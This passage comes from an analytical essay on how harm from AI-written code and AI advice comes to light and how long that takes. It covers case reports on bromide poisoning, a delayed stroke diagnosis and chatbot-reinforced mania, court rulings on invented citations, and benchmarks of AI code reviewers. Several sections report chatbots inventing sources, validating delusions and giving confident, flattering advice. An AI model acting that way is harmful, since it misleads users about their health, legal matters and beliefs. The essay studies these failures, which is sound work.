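- more cases in which the AI tool leaves a signature

The amount of code was growing. The Register cites a tracking website's figure that Claude Code added more than 30.7 billion lines to public projects in 90 days. Signatures may also have become more common. When a developer switches from Copilot's unsigned suggestions to Claude Code, her mistakes become traceable even if she makes no more than before. The monthly counts don't separate these causes.

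In the model, disclosures double every D days, just as introductions do, whatever the discovery lag. Disclosures therefore rise if the volume of code grows while its quality stays constant, and they can rise even if the code gets safer. If flaws per line halved over a year while the volume of code quadrupled, AI tools would still introduce twice as many flaws per day at the end of the year as at the start.

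A falling count would be equally hard to interpret. Developers might have removed more signatures, or the lab might have found fewer fixes.

The list shows that AI tools have written vulnerable code that reached published software, including dozens of severe cases. Unless the language models that verify each case have made mistakes, the count of 78 is a minimum. A rising total matters to maintainers whatever its cause, because each disclosed vulnerability needs a fix, but it doesn't show whether a line written by an AI tool is more dangerous than one written by a person.

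To find that out, researchers would have to group vulnerabilities by the month in which they entered the code instead of the month of disclosure. For example, they could count the vulnerabilities found within a year in all AI-written lines merged in June 2025, divide by the number of lines, and do the same for human-written lines from the same projects and month. Code merged in June 2026 would also get twelve months, so its flaws would have as much time to be found. The search effort would still need to be similar, since a year of searching with the AI tools of 2026 may reveal far more than a year with those of 2025.

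Researchers can also look for flaws themselves instead of waiting for disclosures. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) selects applications by the traces that Claude Code and the app-building service Lovable leave behind, and keeps only those written mostly by AI, judging by the share of commits and lines. Researchers who examine a fixed set of programs like this can find flaws that nobody has reported, regardless of how long the public takes to notice them. Their results still depend on how good the examiners are, and the selection misses applications whose developers delete the traces.

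## How harmful advice comes to light, and after how long

Researchers can often trace faulty code to the commit that introduced it, but they have no similar record for advice. The conversation stays in the user's account, and nothing links it to what they do afterwards. Most evidence about delay therefore comes from individual cases that a doctor, judge or journalist thought worth describing.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (*Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was unhealthy and decided to cut chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. Too much bromide can cause psychosis, along with skin and nerve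 problems. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He spent three weeks in hospital and recovered.

The doctors identified the poison before they heard about the advice. At first the man told them he took no medicines or supplements. The main clue was a high chloride reading that didn't fit his other results. The laboratory's test can register bromide as chloride. He mentioned ChatGPT only after treatment had eased his psychosis. If he hadn't mentioned it, the hospital would have recorded a bromide poisoning with no link to AI.

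Nobody at the hospital saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT. When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning. This makes the man's account plausible, though it doesn't show what he read. The doctors think the original answer probably referred to other uses of bromide, such as cleaning.

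The table compares this case with five others from medical journals, a court ruling and government letters.

| Case | What the AI system supplied | What the user did | Harm | When somebody recognised the problem | Who recognised it | Is the conversation available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline lawsuit, 2023 | At least six invented court decisions | Cited them in court | $5,000 fine | Before the ruling of 22 June 2023 | Opposing lawyers and the court | Some of the output is in the court filings |
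| Stroke warning, reported 2024 | Reassurance about disturbed vision | Stayed at home | Delayed care | About 24 hours later | The patient, when the symptom returned | In part |
| Bromide, reported 2025 | Bromide as a substitute for chloride, by the patient's account | Ate it for three months | Psychosis | After three months | Hospital doctors | No |
| Consultants' report, 2025 | Probably faulty citations and a faulty case summary | Included them in a report dated 4 July | Corrections and a partial refund | By 22 August, 49 days later | An academic | Not in the released letters |
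| Self-treatment, 2025 | A likely diagnosis and drug doses | Took the drug without supervision | Raised liver enzymes | Before February 2026 | Unclear; a blood test showed it | Yes, in full |
| Mania, reported 2026 | Support for delusions and advice against a drug | Refused the drug | Delayed treatment; the AI's part is uncertain | During the same hospital visit | Hospital doctors | Yes, one long conversation |

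How long harmful advice takes to come to light depends on how soon the user feels the harm, whether anybody has a reason to check the advice, and whether the user remembers and mentions it.

### How soon the user feels the harm

The shortest well-documented delay involved a stroke warning. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger et al., 2024) describes a man in his sixties who saw double after a heart procedure. His doctor considered the symptom harmless but told him to see a general practitioner or go to hospital if it came back. When it did, he already suspected a stroke but hoped for a milder explanation, so he asked ChatGPT whether the procedure could disturb his vision. ChatGPT replied that it could, that such problems usually pass, and that he should tell his doctor.

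He stayed at home. About 24 hours later he had a third episode and called an ambulance. Doctors at the hospital diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief loss of blood supply to part of the brain that can precede a stroke. He left after two days with no lasting damage. The delay was short only because the symptom returned. Without the third episode, he would have had little reason to doubt the answer, and his doctors would have had no case to report.

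The published part of ChatGPT's answer contains nothing clearly false, but it doesn't mention stroke. When Saenger and colleagues asked directly whether the symptom could be a stroke, ChatGPT said it could and urged prompt care. Their paper's title blames ChatGPT for the delay, but the case can't establish that, because the man's doctor had also reassured him and he had not followed the doctor's instructions for what to do if the symptom recurred.

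*Patient-initiated conversational AI between appointments in breast cancer care* (Sidiropoulou, da Ponte and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes model errors from pathway errors. A model error is a false or misleading answer. A pathway error occurs when a conversation with an AI system contributes to an unsafe action, omission or delay, even if every statement in it was correct. The man's day at home fits the description of a pathway error.

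Some harms cause no symptom that would make the user suspicious. Sidiropoulou and colleagues imagine a woman with a small breast cancer who comes to the clinic after a chatbot has convinced her that removing the whole breast is safest. Long-term trials found that, for suitable patients with early cancer, this does not improve overall survival compared with a smaller operation followed by radiotherapy. If nobody corrects her, she may have the larger operation, recover well and never learn that she chose it for a mistaken reason.

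In another case, the patient could feel the benefit of the treatment but not the harm. *LLM-supported self-diagnosis and self-treatment of familial Mediterranean fever* (Pauz, Kremer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 34-year-old man who had suffered attacks of fever and stomach pain since early childhood, which almost three decades of tests had not explained. In June 2025 he discussed his symptoms with the AI model DeepSeek, whose answers gradually narrowed to familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited inflammatory disease. He arranged a genetic test himself, bought the drug colchicine in Egypt and started taking it without seeing a specialist.

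The attacks stopped for the first time since his childhood. But a blood test showed that a liver enzyme had risen well above normal, so he paused the drug and later resumed it at half the dose under supervision. Without the test, he would have had good reason to continue at the original dose. In the full conversation, DeepSeek repeatedly advised him to see a specialist but also suggested specific doses in increasingly confident language. Pauz and colleagues conclude that general warnings may not be enough when they come with instructions that a patient can follow alone.

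### Who has a reason to check

In a lawsuit, each side benefits from showing that the other's argument has no basis. The landmark example in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the law lecturer Damien Charlotin, is Mata v. Avianca. Lawyers for a man suing the airline over an injury used ChatGPT to look for precedents and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. The airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations. The man's lawyers at first stood by them and submitted what they claimed were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. On 22 June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly for their conduct after the challenge.

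Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody relied on material invented by AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year. The total reached 1,455 by 17 May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October, according to Vaquill, which sells legal data. The database grew by about five cases a day in both periods. This rate is a poor measure of how often people file invented citations, because a case enters the database only if somebody checks the citation and a judge then writes about it.

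The database can't show how quickly opponents notice, either, because it gives only one date for each case. In Mata v. Avianca, this is the date of the ruling. A researcher would have to look up when the lawyers filed each document and when somebody first questioned it. The AI system involved is also usually unknown. By Vaquill's count, 466 of the 587 US entries that involve lawyers list the tool as "implied" or "unidentified".

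Sometimes the user discovers the mistake first and hides it. Vaquill describes a Colorado lawyer who found the problem before his hearing, didn't tell the court, and falsely blamed an intern. In a later case, a US appeals court wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer in that case had been more forthcoming. Such rulings give lawyers some reason to report their mistakes, but a lawyer whom nobody has challenged may still prefer to stay silent.

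Much legal advice concerns matters with no opposing party to check it. Suppose an AI assistant tells a man the wrong number of witnesses for his will, and he signs it and lives another twenty years. His children discover the mistake after his death, when he can no longer sign a new one, and they may never learn that the advice came from an AI system.

The discovery of errors in professional reports depends even more on chance. In December 2024 DEWR, Australia's employment department, hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system that enforces conditions on welfare payments. Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025. On 22 August a journalist asked the department about the report's references to works that did not exist, and about a real article that Deloitte had cited under the wrong title. The journalist said the article did not make the point Deloitte cited it to support.

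The academic who found the errors, Chris Rudge of the University of Sydney, told Accounting Times that he recognised the titles as fake because he knew his colleagues' work. The department's staff had received the report weeks earlier. Someone who knew the field less well could have searched for each title, but a reader who trusts the author has little reason to. Five days after the first inquiry, the journalist sent DEWR a second one about the court cases the report cited.

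It took longer to establish the cause of the errors than to find them. On 2 September, 60 days after the date of the report, Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had used generative AI to complete citations and summarise a court case, and that this had probably contributed to the mistakes. DEWR's deputy secretary replied that Deloitte had never told her department about the AI's role, and asked Deloitte to return the final payment of A$97,587.

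Deloitte then reviewed the whole report under the direction of its chief risk officer and sent a corrected version on 26 September. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) carries a notice that a further corrected version replaced it on 3 February 2026, seven months after the original. The notice doesn't describe the corrections, so it is unclear whether AI had caused the remaining mistakes. Deloitte (2025) admitted in an apology to the department that it had not followed its own review procedures.

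Deloitte maintained throughout that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. The letters describe damage to both organisations' reputations, but no harm to anyone on welfare. A Canadian case involved the substance of the advice more directly. According to Fortune (2025), the Independent, a news outlet, found that Deloitte had used invented research papers to support cost-effectiveness analyses in a health report for a provincial government. Deloitte Canada also stood by its recommendations.

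Invented references are unusually easy to expose because anyone can search for the title. A poor recommendation with real sources would be much harder to recognise. Fake citations are therefore likely to be overrepresented among known cases of bad professional advice, compared with errors of judgement.

Tax and financial mistakes may go unnoticed until an audit or a loss. Suppose an assistant wrongly tells a self-employed designer that she can deduct all of her rent. She files her tax return, receives a refund six weeks later and takes it as a sign that the advice was right. The tax office may examine the return two years later, or never. Similarly, a saver who follows an assistant's advice to put everything into one industry may be pleased with the advice until that industry's shares fall.

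### What users remember and mention

Many people who ask a chatbot about their health don't then consult a doctor, who might notice a mistake. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a US poll, found that 32% of adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media for health* reports that about 42% of those who asked about physical health did not follow up with a doctor or other professional. Many of them may have had a minor question and received a good answer, but the rest had to discover any mistake themselves.

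Patients who do see a doctor may not mention the chatbot. Sidiropoulou and colleagues note that the conversation is usually missing from the medical record, so clinicians see only its effects, such as a late phone call or a firm preference for one operation. They recommend asking every patient a neutral question about AI use, then finding out what the patient understood and did.

Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, describe a test in which ChatGPT found no interaction between the Covid drug Paxlovid and the heart drug verapamil, a combination that any prescriber would recognise as dangerous. They argue that US malpractice law may require doctors to screen patients for dangerous AI advice. If doctors screened patients routinely, they would catch some mistakes before any harm occurred and trace more of the remaining harms to their source.

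Even patients who mention a chatbot may leave out what they discussed with it. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, treats this as missing clinical evidence, because the conversation may contain the delusion itself. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) shows what a transcript can add. It describes a case in London of a man in his thirties who had taken large amounts of psilocybin, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. After he had behaved abnormally for about a week, his partner and a friend took him to hospital, where he refused an antipsychotic, partly because of advice from ChatGPT.

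He told the doctors about that advice, so they learned of it at once. He also gave them a transcript that let them follow the rest, ending with his time in the emergency department. ChatGPT had told him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but had mostly encouraged his belief in a spiritual awakening and played down the possibility of mania. Nothing in the transcript suggests that he had asked for such support, although he may have in another conversation.

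Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause of his illness and call any contribution by the chatbot speculative. The transcript shows what ChatGPT wrote, but not how he would have behaved without the chatbot. He later said he had become dependent on its replies and had begun to ignore his family, friends and doctors.

After a suicide, a record of the conversation may be the main evidence of what the chatbot and the user wrote to each other. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 news articles about 36 cases in which somebody's mental health had reportedly worsened in connection with chatbot use. Of the 61 articles with enough detail, 35 were about a suicide. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 articles, and only one relied on police or medical documents.

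These are allegations, and Chung and colleagues did not try to verify them. More than half of the 61 articles used the word "alleged". A chat log can show that a chatbot responded badly to someone in distress, but it may contain little about earlier illness, drug use or events at home. The figures count articles, not people, so a death that five newspapers covered counts five times.

It can also be hard to say when the delay began. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on chatbots and mental health, describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point. If a chatbot agrees with a user's odd idea on Monday, a stranger one on Thursday and a dangerous one a week later, a researcher could measure the delay from any of these messages. The user's family may notice that the user has stopped sleeping long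 before anyone reads the conversation.

### Why the cases give no rate and no typical delay

We can't calculate how often AI advice causes harm, because we don't have figures for how many people acted on it or how many were harmed. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) cites OpenAI's statement that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice. A handful of published reports is compatible with one in a million of these users being harmed each week, or about 12,000 cases a year, and also with one in a hundred million, or about 120 cases a year.

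Medical journals also prefer novel cases, so a doctor who treats a second patient for the same mistake may not write a paper about it. In June 2026, Shah and Morrin mentioned only two earlier clinical reports of psychosis linked to a chatbot, one of them the bromide case.

Tests of accuracy supply only part of what is missing. The number of people harmed by wrong answers is

$$H = N \times w \times a \times h$$

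where N is the number of people who ask, w the share who get a wrong answer, a the share of those who act on it, and h the share of those who come to harm. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a test in which experts and non-experts both judged only 31% of ChatGPT's 94 answers to self-diagnosis questions correct. That is evidence about w, for those questions and that model, but the researchers did not measure how often users received a wrong diagnosis or delayed treatment. The formula also leaves out people who came to harm after a correct answer, as the man with double vision may have done.

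The published delays are just as unrepresentative, because ChatGPT has been public only since 30 November 2022 and no case reported by October 2026 could have a delay of more than four years. Lists of disclosed vulnerabilities are truncated in the same way. If an assistant's diet plan raises the risk of heart disease after twenty years, the first cases will appear in the 2040s.

Long delays also make a harm harder to trace to the advice. Suppose bad advice harms 1,000 people within a month and another 1,000 after more than a year. One in ten of the first group mentions the chatbot to a doctor, but only one in a hundred of the second group does, because most have forgotten it. Doctors would hear of 100 quick cases and 10 slow ones, so quick cases would make up 91% of the record but half of all cases.

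### First attempts to count

Health records offer one way to count cases among a known group of patients. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a study that searched records from September 2022 to June 2025 covering 53,974 patients in a Danish psychiatric service. Of more than 10 million notes, 181 contained one of the study's search terms for chatbots. These notes concerned 126 patients, 38 of whom showed signs of possible harm to their mental health.

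The number of chatbot users among the 53,974 patients is unknown. If all of them used chatbots, the 38 with recorded harms would be 0.07% of users. If only the 126 whose notes mention chatbots did, the 38 would be 30%. The true rate could lie outside this range if many harms went unrecorded or if chatbots did not cause the recorded ones.

Many cases were probably missed because, according to PsyPost, the doctors did not routinely ask about chatbots and most of the search terms concerned one brand. The number of notes about possible harm rose over time, but Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among staff. The researchers could not show that chatbots had caused any of the harm.

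That caution can disappear when a study enters an incident database. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) is an entry in a monitor of AI incidents. According to its AI-generated summary, a study of 54,000 patients found that chatbots can worsen delusions, mania and suicidal thoughts. A reader could easily assume that all 54,000 had used a chatbot. The entry also treats the study as a single event, so adding up entries would not give the number of people harmed.

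AI companies know how many people use their products and can search the conversations. Shah and Morrin cite an estimate by OpenAI that 0.07% of its weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate comes from an automated analysis that hasn't been peer reviewed. It matches the lower Danish figure only by coincidence, because OpenAI counted everyone who showed such signs, whatever the cause. Some of these people would have been ill without a chatbot, and the estimate doesn't show how many became worse.

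A smaller service can have experts read some of its conversations. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* reports on 2,035 conversations. Automated screening selected 212 for closer attention, and experts confirmed critical failures in five, about one in 400 of all the conversations. The automated scoring had rated four of those five good. This is a rate of faulty answers rather than harmed patients, since the conversations alone don't show what the users did next.

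*Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* calls for a public register where patients, relatives and health professionals could report harm from chatbots, as they can for side effects of drugs. Reports would arrive sooner than journal articles, and a standard form could record the dates of the conversation, the action and the first symptom. Sidiropoulou and colleagues suggest that future studies record similar intervals, including the time until somebody detects or corrects a mistake. A register would still miss people who never connect the harm with the advice, and calculating a rate would require separate figures on chatbot use.

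A register limited to harm would leave out the benefits. PhillyVoice reports a poll in which about half of the people who used AI for health research felt more confident about visiting their doctor and asking questions. The man with familial Mediterranean fever would appear in the register because of his liver enzymes, with no mention of the diagnosis that his doctors had missed for almost three decades. His success may not be typical. Pauz and colleagues cite two studies in which language models diagnosed between 30% and 65% of cases correctly, compared with 70% to 90% for doctors. Specialists saw him more than seven months after his conversation with DeepSeek, so someone grading the transcript on the day of the conversation could have judged the diagnosis plausible but not known it was right.

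## How much of the later harm can be seen in the transcript

Case reports describe how people discovered a harm, but they rarely show whether a careful reader could have predicted it from the transcript. Researchers can test this fairly directly for code by comparing a reviewer's comments with the bugs people later found and fixed, but the evidence for advice is more indirect.

What a reviewer can achieve depends on where the cause of the harm lies:

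- **In the output.** Devin's undefined name in Firecrawl was visible on the day Devin wrote it.
- **In the surroundings.** The exclusion for empty houses was in the homeowner's insurance policy, which the assistant never saw.
- **In what the user does next.** The man with double vision stayed at home after an answer that contained nothing clearly false.

Some cases, such as Devin's web request without a time limit, belong under both of the first two headings.

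### Bugs that a reviewer could have seen

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had confirmed. In half the changes, a human reviewer had pointed out the bug before the merge. In the other half, people noticed the bug only after the merge, and the researchers used the SZZ algorithm to trace it to the change that introduced it and a language model to discard doubtful matches.

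The AI reviewer received the project as it stood before the change, along with the change and its description. It had no access to the project's later history and no hint that there was a bug. It listed its findings in order of severity, and three language models voted on whether any finding matched the known bug. The table shows how often the bug was among the first five findings.

| Reviewing model | Bugs people found before the merge | Bugs people found after the merge |
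|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |

The best model therefore found almost two thirds of the bugs that were missed before the merge, at an average cost of about $3 per review. The Claude models at the top and bottom of the table were released only five months apart, in February and July 2026. These results are the best evidence for the view that evaluators should examine the output better instead of waiting for outcomes.

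The share for all latent defects is probably lower. Every model did worse on bugs found after the merge, presumably because human reviewers had already caught the easier ones. Bugs that stay hidden for years may be even harder to spot, but the results don't separate bugs by how long they went unnoticed. The benchmark also can't include bugs that nobody has found yet. The changes date from 2015 to 2026, so people wrote much of the code. The results don't show whether mistakes by AI agents are easier or harder to spot.

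Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best AI reviewer together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. This figure follows from how they built the benchmark, which credits people with the half of the bugs they found before the merge and none of the other half. The AI reviewer catches 64.2% of that other half. The figure doesn't measure how many of the later bugs a second human reviewer would have found.

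Across six leading models, the reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their time reading and searching, and ran code in about 8% of their steps.

Some reviewers also accepted the author's claims about the code. In a change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because the author had written in both a comment and the change description that it worked as intended. The same could happen when someone grades a transcript, since a coding agent often explains at length why its solution is correct.

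### The cost of false alarms

A reviewer who flags everything would find every bug, so detection rates mean little without a count of false alarms. Yang and colleagues did not measure false alarms. On changes with a bug found after the merge, Claude Opus 5 reported 6.8 findings on average, and only about one finding in ten matched the known bug. The others could be unrecorded bugs, trivial complaints or mistakes. Every change in the benchmark contained a bug, so the results also don't measure how often the model flags a bug-free change.

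*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) scores reviewers on whether they find a known defect and on what share of their comments a developer could act on. It excludes defects judged impossible for a reviewer to detect, so a score on the remaining 584 would overstate the share of all defects that a reviewer can find.

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) measured false alarms by giving models individual functions, some vulnerable and some harmless. General-purpose models wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 64.7% of all the functions as vulnerable. A security-specialised model, the type the paper argues for, wrongly flagged 9.7% of the harmless functions, and 90.4% of the functions it flagged were vulnerable.

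Even that model would raise many false alarms in ordinary code. Its scores imply that it caught about 84% of the vulnerable functions and that about half of the samples were vulnerable. Suppose a project has 10,000 functions, of which 100 are vulnerable:

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions | 100 | 84 |
| Harmless functions | 9,900 | 960 |

Only 84 of the 1,044 flags, or 8%, would be correct. A developer would have to read about twelve flagged functions to find one vulnerability.

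Reviewers that can test their suspicions may do much better. *SoK* cites a system using the model DeepSeek V4 Pro that searched production code for vulnerabilities, and 94.5% of its reports proved true. The two results are compatible, because an agent searching a whole project can limit its reports to vulnerabilities it has good evidence for, while a model that must give a verdict on every function has to guess when the evidence is weak. The 94.5% figure doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities the system missed.

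### Code that passes the tests but not the maintainers

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares a weak check of AI-written code, automated tests, with a stronger one, review by maintainers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of the SWE-bench benchmark. In the main analysis, METR sent them only solutions that had passed the benchmark's automated tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI model had written each solution.

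The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR uses this rate as the baseline, so a model scores 34/68, or 50%, if maintainers would accept 34% of its solutions. After this adjustment, maintainers would still not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The maintainers saw all of this by reading the code, before anyone used it. Evaluations that rely on automated tests therefore miss many faults that an experienced reader can see.

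A rejection is not evidence of later harm, however. Clumsy code may run for years without trouble, and nobody tracked whether the accepted changes later failed. The maintainers' verdicts also varied, since they rejected almost a third of the human changes that their own projects had once accepted. METR cautions that the models had only one attempt and no feedback, unlike most human developers. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the share rejected may differ for current models.

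### Facts that are missing from the code

Theori, the security firm where Wesie works, had five models from Anthropic and OpenAI build 28 applications. According to Help Net Security, the models built some from a written specification and some from a casual prompt, and made others by rewriting an old PHP program. Theori then searched all of them for vulnerabilities with its own commercial scanner.

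The scanner produced 8,827 detections. Theori merged the duplicates and tried to build a working attack for each of the rest, which left 434 confirmed flaws, or about 15 per application. We can't calculate a false-alarm rate from these figures because we don't know how many of the 8,827 were duplicates. Xint's page about the report, *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, claims that every published finding proved exploitable.

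Theori found very few injection flaws, which let an attacker enter commands through a form or web address. It had expected many, but the models used safe methods for database queries without being told to. The most common problem, at 21% of findings, was resource exhaustion, where an attacker or ordinary traffic can overload the program. Typically, a page had no limit on how many records it returned, or a service had no limit on how many requests it accepted.

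Suppose an AI agent writes a page that loads every past order for a small online shop. The page opens instantly with 300 orders but may bring down the server with three million. A reviewer can see that the code doesn't limit how many orders it loads, but she can't tell from the code how large the shop will become or what limit would suit it. She can still check in the transcript whether the agent asked how many orders to expect or stated its assumption. This check would catch some of the risk on the day of the session, but it can't show which shops will run into trouble.

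Other flaws in the test were fully visible. Nearly half of the critical findings involved exposed secrets, such as a default key copied from a beginner's template. These flaws don't stop the program from working. Access-control flaws that let users see other people's data made up 11% of findings in the small applications but 28% in a large rewritten one. In a large application, the same ownership check has to be right in hundreds of places, so a reviewer may need to read most of the program to find a gap.

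Theori sells the scanner, so it benefits from results that make AI-written code look risky. It tested no human-written applications for comparison, and its figures include only flaws the scanner found. The apps had no real users, so the test can't show how long such flaws stay hidden or how often they do harm.

Yang and colleagues provide further evidence that missing context matters. When they tested AI reviewers on 800 changes from two very large private repositories at one company, detection was up to 25.5% lower than on open-source projects. In the open-source projects, 46.1% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 22.8% in the private code. Finding the others required knowing the project, checking other files or running a test. Across the open-source tasks, the odds of detection were 2.6 times as high for bugs visible in the changed lines as for other bugs.

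This difference in visibility explained only 20% of the gap between public and private code. Some of the rest may be because the models lacked specialist knowledge. The models may also have seen the public projects in training, perhaps including the later fixes, while the private code was certainly new to them. If so, the detection rates for public projects are too high.

A reviewer can sometimes look up facts that are missing from the transcript. One change to yt-dlp, a program that downloads videos, affected how it read livestream pages. Claude Opus 5 retrieved about 25 archived web pages, ran the new code and reported that the code found the video's identifier on only two of the nine livestream pages tested. That information was not in the code, but anyone who looked could have found it. Similarly, an evaluator with a copy of the homeowner's policy could have found the exclusion on the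 day of the conversation. But nobody could have looked up how many orders the shop would have in three years.

### What people do with a correct answer

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios as though the symptoms were their own. They then decided what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had led to this choice. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

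Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. This let the researchers measure where correct information was lost.

| Who named a relevant condition | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The model, when it received the whole scenario | 94.9% on average |
| The model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% to 73.2%, depending on the model |
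| The participant, in the final answer | Under 34.5% |

Part of the loss occurred because participants left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and only seven of those participants supplied more later. The researchers could recognise the omissions because they had the scenarios, but someone grading a real conversation wouldn't know what the patient had left out.

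The larger loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. In roughly half of those cases, the participant still didn't name one. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and left people to choose among them. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were correct, which is hardly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

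A grader could still have found some bad answers in the transcripts. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would recognise the second answer as dangerous. But the grader would have given a good answer a high mark even if the participant ignored it.

People with a language model chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, which had no model, and overall only 43.0% of choices were correct. But the control group was better at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of identifying a relevant one. The participants were healthy, so the experiment measured their decisions rather than any harm. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions or give clearer instructions.

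Bean and colleagues also tested whether simulated patients could replace real ones by having a language model play each patient and consult the same assistants. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. Their choices were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

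The simulation was a poor predictor even of which scenarios people would find difficult. With GPT-4o, when simulated patients were 10 percentage points more accurate on a scenario, real people were only about 3 points more accurate, and the link was about as weak or weaker for the other two models. For naming conditions, simulated and real accuracy were unrelated. Scores on exam-style medical questions weren't much better as a predictor, since models sometimes scored above 80% on a topic where their users scored below 20%. A better simulator might predict more accurately, but these results are a reason for caution about any method that rates advice by simulating what the user will do.

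### Whether users notice

Users know things a grader doesn't, such as their own symptoms and plans. If they could also tell good answers from bad ones, their ratings would make up for some of what the transcript lacks.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, most of them students, five security-related programming tasks. The 33 who could use an assistant built on OpenAI's original Codex model did worse than the other 14 on four of the five. On a database task, 36% of those with the assistant wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without it. Yet on every task, the group with the assistant gave their own answers a higher average security rating than the control group gave theirs.

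Among participants who used the assistant, those whose code was insecure trusted the assistant more than those whose code was secure. On a task about restricting access to files, the average trust rating was 4.0 for participants with insecure code and 1.5 for those with secure code. One plausible reason is that participants who knew enough to doubt the assistant also knew how to correct it. Of the secure answers, 87% involved significant edits to the assistant's code.

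The difference in security is less certain than the difference in confidence. When Perry and colleagues combined the tasks and allowed for experience, the difference in security narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites another experiment, by Sandoval and colleagues, in which people with an assistant introduced only 10% more security bugs. Theori's applications suggest that current models have largely stopped making the database mistake. The 2022 error rates are therefore a poor guide to current tools, but users may still miss the mistakes that remain.

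More recent evidence comes from conversations about personal matters. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, from one week in December 2025, for those that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. For example, Claude sometimes confirmed a user's belief that the authorities were following him, or wrote a series of messages for a user to send to a romantic partner. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

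Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that used these ratings to find harmful advice would tend to overlook the conversations that most needed attention.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the risk had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, they found evidence that users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. In another 0.018%, or about 270, users seemed to have acted against their values. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it. Most of the users with false beliefs still held them, so they expressed no regret.

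These figures are probably too low, because the researchers could count a case only if its effects appeared in the same conversation. Someone who regrets a message a month later is unlikely to return to the old chat and mention it. The classifiers also make mistakes. More than 95% of their severity ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A high rating also doesn't prove that a user misjudged the conversation, since some people may want an assistant to make decisions for them.

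An examiner who reads the conversation can recognise a risk in advice that the user rates highly, but can't tell from the text whether the user will act on that advice.

### How far examination can replace follow-up

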